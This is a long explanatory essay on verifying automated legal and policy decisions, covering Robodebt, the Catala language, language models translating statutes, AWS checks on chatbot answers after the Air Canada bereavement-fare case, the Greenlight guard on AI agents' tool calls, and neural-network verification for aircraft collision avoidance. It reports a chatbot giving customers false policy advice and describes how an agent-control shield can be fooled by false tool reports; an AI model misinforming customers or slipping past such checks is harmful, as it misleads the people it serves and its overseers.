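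No formula could have fixed the scheme without more data. Compare the worker with someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and drew the same $600 payments in the second half of the year. The second person owes $5,200 and the worker owes nothing, yet both have an annual income of $26,000. A program that receives only the annual total and the payments must give both the same answer, so it must be wrong about at least one. The agency needed payslips or bank statements, but the scheme in effect left recipients to disprove the debt, as LSJ, an Australian law journal, explains. Before Robodebt, officials used averaging relatively rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement.

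A clerk could have found this counterexample by hand, so the lack of a verifier doesn't explain Robodebt. In passages of its report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the commission criticises internal legal advice for making "an extraordinary assumption" that a debt produced by averaging meant the recipient had failed to report a change in income. A formal specification would have helped mainly by putting that assumption in writing before the first letters went out, so that an outside body could challenge it. According to The Standard, the commission recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. Such a body could have put the worker's case to the department and asked for an answer.

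Even the fortnightly specification contains a legal question, because somebody has to decide which fortnight a wage belongs to when an employer's pay period overlaps two. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), a statement by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a separate problem in which Services Australia apportioned income wrongly for years before the law changed in December 2020. A proof that a program matched the agency's apportionment rule would not have revealed that the rule might be unlawful.

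### A language built around exceptions

Statutes are awkward to program because they usually state a general rule and then modify it, sometimes many pages later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, exempts up to $250,000 of the gain from tax when people sell their main home. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another cancels the exemption for anyone who used it on a different sale in the previous two years.

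Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced Catala, a programming language that follows this structure. In the French administrations they studied, lawyers wrote a plain-language description of a law and programmers coded from it, often without looking at the statute. The description tended to be incomplete, so the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work side by side on one document, where the programmer writes the code for each article of the law directly beneath it and the lawyer reviews it. When parliament amends an article, the programmer can see which code to change.

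Catala's treatment of exceptions comes from default logic, a branch of logic for rules that hold unless something overrides them. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate it with a made-up tax of 20%, which falls to 10% for households earning $10,000 or less and to 15% for those with three or more children. In slightly simplified notation, the tax rate is

⟨ income ≤ 10,000 : 10%, children ≥ 3 : 15% | true : 20% ⟩.

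The exceptions are to the left of the bar and the general rule is to the right. If no exception applies, the program uses the general rule, provided that rule's condition holds. If exactly one exception applies, it replaces the general rule. If two apply at once, the program reports a conflict and stops, even when both would give the same result. A poor family with three children gets an error message, because the made-up law does not settle which rate the family should pay. Lawyers can resolve the conflict by ranking the exceptions, perhaps in the taxpayer's favour, and the programmer then adds the ranking to the code.

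The compiler, which translates Catala into ordinary programming languages that government computers can run, could introduce errors. Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant called F* to prove that the central step, which turns default logic into conventional code, preserves the program's meaning. Their original theorem was false, which they discovered only when they tried to check it in F*. The proof leaves out some features of the language. The working compiler is also a separate program, and they compared its hundred or so relevant lines with the proof by eye. Goutagny and colleagues later found small rounding differences between Catala's Python output and its reference interpreter, and contributed a fix.

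A correct compiler will also faithfully translate a misreading of the law. To test whether lawyers could catch one, Merigoux and colleagues gave part of Section 121 and its Catala version to 18 French law students who had never programmed. After a short introduction and 15 minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly. Five of those seven had missed an error the researchers had planted, a "≥" in place of a "≤", and so were ready to certify a wrong program. The researchers still call the results very encouraging after a two-hour crash course, and the students did not know American tax law.

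### What the French encodings uncovered

Merigoux and colleagues first encoded France's family benefits, which rest on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. Their results matched those of the official online simulator in every test they could run. They then read the source code of OpenFisca, the open-source project behind the simulator, and found a mistake that the tests had missed. An income cap on the benefit does not apply to families with one child in the overseas territories, but OpenFisca applied it until its developers corrected the error.

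Housing benefits, a larger and messier case, go to more than 5.5 million people and cost about €18 billion a year. The family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates the payments. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, wanted to compare CNAF's code with the law. CNAF had published the code of its main system, which dates from about 1997, but in a form they found unreadable, and it had not published the code of a newer system. They therefore wrote their own program from 106 pages of statutes and regulations, which took 50 hours in lawyer–programmer pairs and another 120 hours of legal research and programming.

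The researchers found errors in the law itself. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022. The researchers also found signs that programmers' decisions had shaped the forms that claimants fill in. One form asks for the date a child was conceived, which is medical information, probably because using that date made the calculation easier.

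Interviews with officials revealed that the ministries supervising CNAF could not see its source code and lacked the expertise to inspect or reproduce it. CNAF chose the improvement targets that the ministries set for it. The researchers responded by turning their Catala program into a simulator that explains each step of a calculation and cites the relevant article of law. A ministry that suspects an error can now calculate a household's benefit itself and ask CNAF to explain any difference, although the simulator does not establish which result is right.

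### Generating the awkward cases

Agencies usually test such programs on households that their staff invent, and staff tend to overlook unusual combinations of circumstances. CUTECat, the tool that Goutagny and colleagues built, looks for those combinations automatically. It runs the program on one household, records every condition that determined the result, then reverses the last condition and uses a constraint solver to find a household that fits the new set of conditions. It repeats this until it has tried every path through the program, which takes only four households for the made-up income tax.

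| Income | Children | What applies | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | low-income exception | $0 |
| $0 | 3 | both exceptions | conflict |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | general rule | $2,000 |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | large-family exception | $1,500 |

An income of $10,000.01 is awkward for a lawyer to check by hand, so CUTECat can look for round numbers that follow the same path through the program.

The tool took 6 hours and 37 minutes on a desktop computer to generate 186,390 test households for the French housing benefits paid to tenants. It found one conflict, between the rule for people who share a flat and the rule for people who rent a single bedroom. Both apply to somebody who shares a rented bedroom. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the authorities how to resolve it. They considered the case unlikely and gave no interpretation.

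Because the existing code was mature and contained few errors, Goutagny and colleagues also introduced 20 faults into a restricted version of it, for instance by deleting or duplicating an exception. CUTECat found all 20, in about half a second each on average. These faults make the program stop, so the tool can recognise them without knowing any law. If a programmer had typed 15% where the statute sets 10%, every test would run without stopping, and a person would have to notice the wrong amount. The tool also handles dates and lists only partly, so its search is incomplete for calculations that use them. Some of the households it generates cannot exist, such as overseas tenants in a housing zone that has no overseas territory, and experts have to rule these out.

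### How far governments have adopted it

Government interest in "rules as code", the practice of publishing law in a form that computers can execute, predates Catala. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces it to New Zealand's Better Rules programme, which began in 2018, and notes that Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year. In 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales translated its community gaming regulation into code, and the state's consumer agency used the code to build a compliance tool.

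The same paper, from November 2026, reports that the French public finance administration (DGFiP) has used Catala to code parts of its tax law. The DGFiP keeps a public repository for an income tax program in Catala, with separate labels for questions that a lawyer–programmer pair has worked through, questions whose solution is in the code, and legal interpretations that the DGFiP has approved. The last label helps with accountability because it records that the administration, rather than a single programmer, stands behind a reading of the law. This doesn't establish that Catala calculates anyone's actual tax bill. When Merigoux and colleagues described the existing system in 2021, it ran on 80,000 lines of code in the administration's own language, and a system that large is slow to replace. Researchers also still lead the Catala project, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala”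 project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026).

### Statutes translated by language models

Fifty hours of paired work on one benefit costs little compared with a failed payroll system, but a country has thousands of pages of such law. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, therefore built a benchmark for language models that write Catala. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given a few examples, produced syntactically valid code for French tax law 88.8% of the time. Such code has no grammatical errors but can still get the law wrong, like the program that five French law students were ready to certify.

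*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) also reports high scores for form. In that study, GPT-4o translated the data breach notification laws of 13 US states into Python that almost always compiled, and it identified most features of the legal text accurately. The Python represents the structure of the law and does not calculate an amount, so there are fewer ways for a subtle error to hurt somebody.

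Getting the right answer is harder. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), models translated tax rules and taxpayers' circumstances into Prolog, a logic programming language, without an expert translation to work from. Smaller models solved at most a handful of cases this way. Every larger model solved at least 10%, and OpenAI's o3 did better with this method than with any other the researchers tried. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they probably translate better.

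Changes in the law cause another problem, because an agency reviewing old payments has to apply the law as it stood at the time, and Robodebt reached back years. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a study in which language models asked to work a single amendment into a German statute got the text exactly right only half the time. It also cites a benchmark of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, on which nine models were strongly biased towards the newer version of the law. The paper itself tests model-written rules on the status of small Korean firms against records from outside the system. Benefits agencies could similarly test their rules against cases that courts have already decided. CUTECat would catch contradictions in a machine translation of the law into code, but it would not catch a consistent program based on a repealed article.

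### "Reasonable" and other terms left open

Legislatures leave some words vague on purpose. Suppose a statute lets an agency waive a debt if the recipient had a "reasonable excuse" for reporting income late. The legislature cannot list every excuse in advance, so it leaves officials to judge each case and courts to correct them. A programmer who encodes the phrase as "spent at least three days in hospital" has made a rule the legislature never passed, and the computer will apply it to thousands of people before any judge reviews it.

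The legal scholar Hildebrandt has a broader version of this concern and concludes from it that computational law has no future in constitutional democracies. She argues that treating the rule of law as a system of abstract rules from which answers follow turns it into rule *by* law, an instrument for whoever enacts or deploys the rules. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, raises a related worry about legal effect, meaning the consequences a statute has because legal institutions attribute them to it. That attribution is part of how law protects people, and if a computer simply carries out the consequences, people may have less opportunity to contest them.

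Merigoux and colleagues reply that Catala is meant for computational law, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the terms are well defined and little is left to human judgement. They cite with approval a 1956 article by Layman Allen, an early advocate of symbolic logic in legal drafting, who held that courts should go on filling gaps in legislation. The exemption in Section 121 depends on whether a house was the seller's "principal residence", which can be disputed. Their program takes the periods of residence as an input instead of determining them, and calculates the tax from there. An agency could handle "reasonable excuse" in the same way, with a named official entering yes or no and a court able to reverse the entry. The guarantee would then cover only the arithmetic after that judgement, and the log would show who made it.

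Advocates also point out that programmers already interpret the law, mostly out of sight. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, the article on the housing benefits study, identifies three ways developers do this unnoticed when they translate law into code. They can be imprecise about a rule, simplify it, or make part of it invisible. The tax scholar Sarah Lawsky, whose work on the logic of statutes inspired Catala, argues that the language could hold governments more accountable than today's "forms, worksheets, and secret programs" do, in the words of an abstract on TaxProf Blog's *Lawsky*.

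This reply works for calculations that governments have already automated, since a published interpretation is easier to challenge than a hidden one. It is a weaker defence of automating more. Officials told Merigoux and colleagues that when CNAF says it cannot implement a housing regulation, the ministry rewrites the regulation. This transfers power from lawmakers to programmers, and a better language might make that more tempting, because a minister who wants a new benefit to run smoothly has a reason to replace "reasonable" with a number. Even a well-defined phrase can require a choice. Catala counts durations in days, so whoever encodes "two years" has to decide how many days that is, and someone's exemption may depend on that number.

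### Whom the agency investigates

A verified calculation guarantees that, for every household *x*, the agency pays the amount *E*(*x*) that the law prescribes. A risk model assigns the household a score *R*(*x*), and officials investigate if the score exceeds a threshold. The guarantee does not involve *R*, so it would still hold if the model selected people for investigation by nationality.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 families, and 50 families in each have made a mistake on a form. Officials randomly check 200 families in the first group and 100 in the second, so they should find about 10 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. All 15 demands for repayment may be correct to the cent, but the first group receives twice as many despite making the same number of mistakes. A developer who later trains a model on mistakes found per family, rather than per check, will wrongly conclude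 that the first group is riskier.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face supervisory action over childcare benefits, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The consequences were severe because the authority treated small errors as fraud, and a program that applied these harsh rules perfectly would have ruined the same families.

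In France, CNAF both calculates housing benefits and scores the people who receive them. A legal challenge published by Amnesty International (2024) describes a monthly risk score based on data about claimants and their relatives, at an agency whose benefits reach 32.3 million people. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* found that the model systematically gave higher scores to vulnerable people, including single parents and people on disability benefits. Even a flawless Catala version of the housing rules would not change those scores. The tax administration's staff are also translating income tax rules into Catala, while the administration uses AI to target more than 57% of its checks on businesses and more than 63% of its checks on individuals, according to the DGFiP (2026).

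A verifier could examine the risk model and prove that nationality alone never changes a score. But the model could still single out immigrants through what Amnesty calls a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature such as a postcode that correlates with nationality. A stronger specification would limit the difference in selection rates between groups, but somebody would have to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is lawful. Measuring that difference requires data on the applicants as well as the model. The Institute established the Dutch disparity by analysing all the childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018, along with records of whom the authority had chosen to check.

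## Customer chatbots: testing answers against a formalised policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers cheaper bereavement fares. According to its chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, and applied for the difference on 17 November. Air Canada refused because the policy on its website, which the chatbot's reply had linked to, did not allow customers to claim a bereavement fare after travelling.

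Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and mostly won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its information was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal member took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that the correct information was on another page of the site, but did not explain why customers should trust one part of the site over another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

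Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal decided the case without it. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls the decision an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. Deciding who is responsible for a company's own chatbot therefore seems fairly easy. It is harder to see how a company can take reasonable care over answers that none of its staff have read, since chatbots built on language models compose a new answer each time and nobody can approve the answers in advance. But software can compare each answer with the company's policy before the customer sees it.

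### From a policy document to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists the types of variable as yes-or-no values, whole numbers, decimals and choices from a fixed list. Most rules are if–then statements. Each variable also has a plain-language description, and a vague one can cause errors later. If the description of *tenureMonths* is only "How long the employee has worked", the software may not convert a customer's "2 years" into 24.

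People can then review the result, but the tool does not require it. It displays the rules in English built from fixed templates, so a language model cannot introduce new mistakes at this stage, and links each rule to the sentences that support it. It also flags rules that contradict one another. Reviewers can enter a question and answer with the verdict they expect, or look at scenarios the software generates from the rules and mark any that should be impossible. The company saves the approved rules as a numbered version that nobody can alter.

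When a customer asks the chatbot a question, three language models separately translate the question and the proposed answer into the policy's variables. Each translation consists of premises (the facts of the customer's case) and a claim (what the answer asserts). A solver then compares the premises and claim with the policy's rules. The solver is a program that determines whether any values of the variables can make a set of formulas true.

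### Four customers with late flights

Take an invented airline that refunds the fare if it cancels a flight, or if the flight leaves at least five hours late and the passenger chooses not to travel. It gives no other refunds. The variables *cancelled*, *travelled* and *refund* are each yes or no, and *delay* is a number of hours. The rules are:

1. If *cancelled*, then *refund*.
2. If *delay* ≥ 5 and not *travelled*, then *refund*.
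3. If not *cancelled*, and either *delay* < 5 or *travelled*, then not *refund*.

Four customers ask about refunds, and in each case the chatbot proposes to answer that the airline owes one.

| What the customer reports | Premises | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight was six hours late, so the customer went home | *delay* = 6, not *travelled* | valid | rule 2 |
| The flight ran, three hours late | not *cancelled*, *delay* = 3 | invalid | rule 3 |
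| The flight was six hours late | *delay* = 6 | satisfiable | depends on whether the customer flew |
| The flight was six hours late and the customer "left at midnight" | *delay* = 6, *travelled* unclear | ambiguous | the models disagree |

For the customer who went home, the solver searches for a situation that satisfies the rules and the premises but in which the airline owes nothing. Rule 2 excludes every such situation, so the answer is valid. In general, an answer is valid if the claim *C* is true in every situation that satisfies the rules *M* and the premises *P*. It is invalid if *C* is false in all of them, and satisfiable if *C* is true in some and false in others.

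If the customer mentions only the delay, the verdict is "satisfiable", and the solver gives one example where the answer holds, a passenger who stayed behind, and one where it doesn't, a passenger who flew. The chatbot can then change its answer to "yes, provided you did not take the flight". The phrase "left at midnight" could mean boarding the plane or leaving the airport. By default, all three models must agree on a translation. When they don't, the tool returns two of the interpretations and a situation in which they differ, so that the chatbot can ask the customer which is right.

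The same procedure, applied to Air Canada's bereavement page, should have marked the chatbot's advice as invalid. The page ruled out claims made after travel, but the chatbot said customers could make them.

The solver is most useful where a policy's rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the product, gives the example of a park that charges $37.50 for admission in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and 10% tax brings the total to $35.75. A senior with $35.40 seems to be 35 cents short, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both approved a chatbot answer saying so. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credit cuts the discount to 25%, which raises the pre-tax total to $38.125. The senior can cover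 $15 of this with credit that costs $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, which comes to $35.34 with tax. The solver found this combination because it does not skip options that look unpromising.

### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which announced the product's general release that August, promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Bayless and colleagues also report a figure of about 99%, but for soundness, which they define as 1 minus the share of all checked answers that the tool wrongly declared valid, so a tool that never declared anything valid would score 100%.

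The first version of the paper, from November 2025, reports soundness of 99.2%. In a later version under the same title, An, Bayless and colleagues tested the tool three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these and incorrect in 558. The table compares the tool with a simpler method, where three language models read the policy and must all approve the answer.

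| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Wrong answers confirmed (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% |
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| Three language models as judges | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |

On its strictest setting, the tool declined to confirm 85% of the correct answers (962 of them), and it made the right decision only 42.4% of the time overall. Of the 179 answers it did confirm, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. An and colleagues instead measure wrong confirmations as a share of all requests, arguing that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often any given request will end in a wrong approval. A customer who has just received a confirmed answer would care more about how often confirmed answers are wrong.

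Repeated translation helps mainly by making the tool confirm fewer answers. Requiring three matching translations instead of one removed 17 wrong confirmations but also 148 correct ones, and the error rate among confirmed answers fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. The language-model judges had an error rate of 7.6% and confirmed more than twice as many correct answers, so using logic has an advantage, but a smaller one than the soundness figures suggest. The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones would probably be better translators and judges.

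An and colleagues reply that an unconfirmed answer is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to a human. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the tool classed as valid from 9% to 46%. However, the same tool had guided the revisions. In a separate test, two other automatic judges assessed answers after up to ten rounds of revision, and soundness was only 90% and 94% by their assessments. Those judges also make mistakes. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is a long wait in a chat.

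Human review made a large difference in a case study of Ryanair's refund policy. Before review, the tool confirmed 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After several person-hours of corrections, it confirmed 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The test was small, and the reviewers had used some of the same questions while making their corrections.

No independent evaluation of the product seems to exist. Most of the people who wrote the paper work at Amazon, and outsiders cannot repeat the main test because its data are not public. An and colleagues made the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition from a correct one, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistakes.

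### A valid proof about the wrong rule

In *Prove it part 2*, AWS writes that the tool "never asserts something it cannot prove". This is true of the formulas, because the solver is sound, meaning that it never derives a false conclusion from true premises. Its proof shows that the claim follows from the rules and the premises. But language models translate the policy into rules and the conversation into premises and a claim, and AWS acknowledges in its documentation that these translations may contain errors.

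Suppose a language model translated "at least five hours" as "more than five hours" when it turned the refund policy into formal rules. A passenger goes home when a flight is exactly five hours late, and the chatbot refuses a refund. The tool would mark the refusal as valid, and its proof would be correct under those rules. Having three models translate the conversation would not help, because all three rely on the same mistaken rules.

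The tool can also miss facts that the policy has no variable for. AWS gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If the rules mention doctor's notes but not whether they are genuine, the tool may mark the answer as valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as a part it could not translate, and the company has to take that warning seriously.

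Ryanair's policy caused a different problem. It begins by denying a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to board. The language model wrote both the denial and this exception as absolute rules. A passenger who was refused boarding was therefore both entitled and not entitled to a refund, so the tool returned a fifth verdict, "impossible". Catala has built-in support for exceptions, but here a person had to rewrite the rule.

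### Checking that a rule means what people meant

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses its title term for translating informal wishes into checkable specifications. Lahiri distinguishes this from translating a complete text into logic, because what people ask for is usually incomplete. His subject is AI-written software, but a refund policy raises the same difficulty. A program can be tested against its specification, but only the person who wanted the program can say whether the specification is right.

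Examples can partly replace that person. Lahiri checks a specification against pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The specification should accept every correct pair and reject a pair when its output is changed to a wrong one. One study he describes included a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no duplicates, but a program that always returned an empty list would pass, because the specification didn't require the common elements to appear in the result.

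The refund rules would have the same fault without rule 3, because rules 1 and 2 state only when the airline owes a refund. The correct output for the passenger whose flight ran three hours late is "no refund", but rules 1 and 2 would still accept the output if it were changed to "refund". The check would therefore return "satisfiable" instead of "invalid" for the chatbot's wrong promise. A reviewer might well approve the two rules, since each is correct.

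Reading rules is hard even for specialists, as it was for the law students who approved a faulty line of Catala. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested people reviewing changes to rules for access to computer systems. On the hardest task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when a tool summarised which requests the rules allowed. Company policies can be far longer than the rules in such exercises. Bayless and colleagues turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

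Asking people about cases is easier. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped to develop, generates several programs from one request, looks for an input on which they differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. An airline could likewise ask its refunds manager about the five-hour passenger, and the answer would settle whether the rule needs "≥" or ">".

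Some questions would still have no agreed answer. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who took the late flight qualify. Bayless and colleagues conclude that "only humans with authority" can settle what such a policy meant. A majority vote among translations can't settle it. In *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), experts judged translations of 20 security requirements, and the majority version was unsafe for five of them.

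Acar and Goldweber, who work at AWS, propose identifying where the candidate translations disagree instead of voting on them. Their software orders the translations from strictest to most lenient, then looks for the most lenient one that is still sufficient to satisfy the text and the strictest one that is still necessary. For the Ryanair sentence, "at least five hours late and did not travel" is sufficient for a refund on either reading, and "at least five hours late" is necessary on either reading. The wording therefore leaves open only the case of passengers who waited at least five hours and then flew. A cautious chatbot would promise a refund to those who waited that long and did not fly, and would refer those who did fly to the airline without refusing them.

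This selection was safe in all 20 cases. But a language model still has to judge whether each step from one candidate to the next fits the text, and the guarantee holds only if the model never wrongly accepts a step. In 152 further cases, the researchers found at least three unsafe selections.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett try another check on two Texas legal codes. They turn a statement into logic, translate the logic back into English, formalise that English again, and have a solver compare the two formulas. A mismatch reveals an error, but a match is weaker evidence because a model that reads "at least" as "more than" would produce the same wrong formula both times.

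### From answers to actions

AWS has since extended the approach to AI agents, which act for a company by calling tools such as its payment system. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes Greenlight, which AWS offers in preview as of December 2026. Greenlight checks each tool call against rules that people have approved and blocks any call that breaks them. It works as a shield outside the agent's control and denies access to every tool the company has not allowed. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies.

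Checking an action avoids one of the two translations. To pay a refund, an agent has to send a structured request with an amount and a booking number, so no model needs to interpret a sentence. But a language model still drafts the rules, and some policies can't be translated into formal rules. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) says that a finance department can set a cap on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. Another analyst quoted there notes that the proof assumes each tool's report is true. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the agent may refund a stranger without breaking a rule. This is the same kind of model gap as the jammed valve in the water tank.

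### What an auditor can learn from the log

When Automated Reasoning checks marks an answer valid, it returns the premises and claim, the parts it could not translate, the rules that prove the claim, and the version of the policy. AWS advises companies to log the supporting rules for audits. Bayless and colleagues note that a third party could use this information to derive the verdict again with a different theorem prover, so an auditor would not have to trust AWS's solver.

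Had Air Canada kept such a log, the tribunal could have examined more closely whether the airline took reasonable care. An invalid verdict on the chatbot's answer would have meant that the airline sent the advice despite a warning. If the verdict was valid, the tribunal could have compared the premises with the conversation and the rules with the bereavement page. A mistake in the premises would point to the translation software and whoever set the level of agreement it required, while a mistake in the rules would point to the people who approved that version, if the airline had recorded their names. The log would not have reduced what Air Canada owed Moffatt, but such a record could help an airline recover money from a supplier, or help a regulator decide whether the mistake was isolated.

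An auditor learns much less about whether the policy is lawful. Suppose consumer law entitles passengers to cash when an airline cancels a flight, but the airline's policy offers only a voucher. The chatbot refuses cash, the tool marks the refusal as valid, and the log fills with thousands of proofs that such refusals followed the policy. The log might be useful evidence against the airline, but only to somebody who already suspects the rule is illegal. To find the conflict automatically, a regulator would also have to formalise the statute and use a solver to search for a case where the law entitles a passenger to cash and the policy does not.

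Omissions in a policy are just as easy to overlook. The invented airline's policy does not mention illness. If a passenger misses a flight because of an emergency operation, rule 3 ("we give no other refunds") makes "no refund" a valid answer, since the flight ran on time. Without rule 3, the verdict would be satisfiable, and the chatbot would have a reason to pass the case to a person. Rule 3 therefore decides cases that its writer may never have considered, and the only sign of this in the log may be an untranslated phrase about a hospital.

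Moffatt's claim shows another limit of checking answers against a policy. Air Canada correctly answered that nobody could claim the bereavement fare after travelling under its policy, and a checker would have declared that answer valid. The tribunal still awarded damages because the chatbot's earlier advice had changed what the airline owed. A model built from the fare policy alone would have no variable for that advice.

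## Aircraft collision avoidance: verifying a neural network for a safety regulator

An airline can write down everything that decides a refund, because it made the rules. Whether two aircraft collide depends on how they move, so a proof also needs a world model of flight. The specification is simpler than a refund policy. The software should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation. A safety regulator must approve such software before anyone may rely on it in flight, so the regulator weighs the evidence before anything has gone wrong.

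### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. ACAS X is a family of successors to that system, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. It uses seven quantities: the distance between the aircraft it protects (the ownship) and the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Its horizontal logic then issues one of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn required) and turns to the left or right at 1.5 degrees a second (weak) or 3 degrees a second (strong). The version for airliners advises pilots to climb or descend instead.

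Engineers computed these advisories instead of writing them by hand. They described an encounter as a series of situations in which each advisory leads to various next situations with certain probabilities. They then used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score every advisory in every situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it out left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still needed over 2 GB. Older certified aircraft computers can hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

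Julian and his co-workers therefore trained a neural network of only 2.4 MB to reproduce the scores. Two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error in the network's copy can rank the wrong one first. With an ordinary training method, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Penalising errors that would change the ranking raised this to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network still did better than the table on most measures, probably because it smoothed out the table's abrupt steps. To save time, engineers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation.

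The table did not include reasons either, but it had a finite number of entries, and the software used the nearest entry for any situation in between. Given enough time, an inspector could have checked every entry. A network also computes scores for every point between those entries, so there is no complete list to inspect.

### Splitting a network into cases

The ACAS Xu networks consist of ReLU units, the most common building block of the period. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and passes the sum along. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input breaks a given property. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, a 91-digit number and far too many to check one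 by one.

A verifier avoids most of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input *x* and two units:

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), output *y* = *a* + *b*.

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 2, and we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 2. A quick estimate bounds each unit separately. Since *a* is at most 2 and *b* is at most 1, *y* is at most 3. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because *a* and *b* can't both be large at once.

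So the verifier splits on *a*. If *a* is on, *x* is positive, which forces *b* off, and *y* = *x* is at most 2. If *a* is off, *x* is zero or negative, and *y* = −*x* is at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so it always holds. Two units have four possible on/off patterns, but the verifier needed only two cases because fixing *a* also settled *b*. If we had asked for *y* ≤ 1.5, the case with *a* on would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 1.8.

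Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, postpones splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints, by letting units temporarily break the on–off rule and then repairing them one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. On the aircraft networks, it often needed to split on only about a tenth of the units.

No such shortcut can be relied on for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, by running the network once, but that finding one or ruling it out may take a time that grows exponentially with the number of units. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If *p*, *q* and *r* are each 0 or 1, the expression

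1 − max(0, 1 − (*p* + *q* + *r*))

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One ReLU unit can therefore represent the clause "*p* or *q* or *r*". A network can combine thousands of such clauses, and a verifier that always found an input satisfying them all would solve 3-SAT, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

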